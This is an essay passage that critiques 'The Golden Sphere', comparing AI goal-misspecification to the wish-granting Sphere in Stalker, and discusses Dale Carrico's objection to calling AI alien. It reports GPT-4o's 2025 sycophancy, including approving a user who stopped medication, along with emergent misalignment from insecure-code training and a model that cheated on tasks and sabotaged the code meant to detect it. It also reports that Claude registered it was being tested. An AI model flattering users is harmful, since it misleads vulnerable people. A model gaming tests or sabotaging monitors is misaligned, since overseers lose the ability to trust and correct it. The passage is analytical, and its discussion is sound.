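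*The Golden Sphere* argues that companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year to reach something that will grant our wishes. Its account of how the Sphere works comes from Andrei Tarkovsky's film *Stalker* (1979), which replaces the Sphere with a Room. In the film, a stalker called Porcupine asks the Room for his dead brother back, receives a lot of money instead, and hangs himself. The essay concludes that the Sphere grants the wish you hold, even if you state a different one.

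But Porcupine's story isn't in the novel. In the book, Redrick begs the Sphere to look into his soul and work out what he wants, and the story ends before anything happens. The essay acknowledges this just after stating as fact that the Sphere "reads what is there". The hidden wish is only partly Tarkovsky's invention. Redrick assumes something like it in his plea, and a review of the novel on communist.red describes an orb "said to grant" subconscious wishes. But this is only what people in the novel believe, and the Strugatskys never confirm that the Sphere does anything.

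The essay's main example is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which used a new signal based on users' feedback. The model began telling people what they wanted to hear, and even approved when someone said they had come off their medication and reported radio signals coming through the walls. OpenAI withdrew the update and explained that the new signal had weakened the one that kept flattery in check. We have no reason to think that OpenAI secretly wanted a flatterer either. It presumably wanted to serve its users well, used their approval as a measure, and got more approval. Conitzer's anteater farm fits this case better than the Room does, because the ants wanted safety but rewarded dead anteaters.

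The comparison still shows that a measured goal may differ from the intended one, and that a capable system may find the difference. Two other results in *The Golden Sphere* suggest that systems can also fail in less orderly ways. Researchers trained models on the narrow task of writing insecure code without disclosing that it was insecure, and the models also recommended violence and suggested that humans should be enslaved. Anthropic found that a model that had learned to cheat on one task also sabotaged code meant to detect such behaviour, in 12% of attempts. Nobody had wished for these results or measured for them, so the essay's line that "the Sphere grants the measure" is too simple.

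OpenAI could also roll back its update, whereas no one expects to be able to take back a wish. But it could do so only because it had noticed the problem and still controlled the model, and neither is guaranteed with a superintelligence.

### Who is responsible for the alien

In *Artificial Intelligence as Alien Intelligence*, the critic Dale Carrico rejects describing AI as alien. Carrico was answering a 2015 *New York Times* article by the design theorist Benjamin Bratton, who dismissed the malevolent machines of film and suggested that we really fear a machine to which we are irrelevant. "Worse than being seen as an enemy is not being seen at all," Bratton wrote, which is close to Lem's remark about invaders without a motive. Carrico asks why we should give up "diabolical malevolence" as folklore but keep "diabolical indifference", and argues that if a bulldozer with an unconscious driver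 swerves into a crowd, we gain nothing by crediting the bulldozer with a mind.

Carrico's larger worry is that talk of alien minds hides the people responsible. Some writers, for example, blamed the 2008 financial crisis on inscrutable trading software, but he blames the bankers and regulators who used it. He also argues that the answer to "killer robots" is to hold their designers, makers and operators to account. Talk of alien minds continues, and TechSpot reports that researchers are beginning to treat large language models more like alien beings than computer programs.

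The best reply to the bulldozer comparison is that some AI systems now behave in ways we can't explain or predict without asking what they represent and what they are trying to do. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs inside Claude that it registered it was being tested, which a bulldozer doesn't do, and they supported this finding with independent methods. We can accept this without deciding whether Claude is conscious or calling it an alien. Carrico was also writing when he could still describe AI as a serial failure, which he couldn't plausibly do now.

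The reply doesn't answer his point about responsibility, which is that even if a model cheats on its tests, the company that trained and deployed it is still responsible for what the model does. *The Golden Sphere* is vulnerable to this point because it argues that blaming greedy executives lets the rest of us off too easily. That argument has some merit, since users' approval helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. But a patient whose hospital buys an AI system had no part in training it and may not know it is there, so the comparison to a stalker fits the patient poorly.
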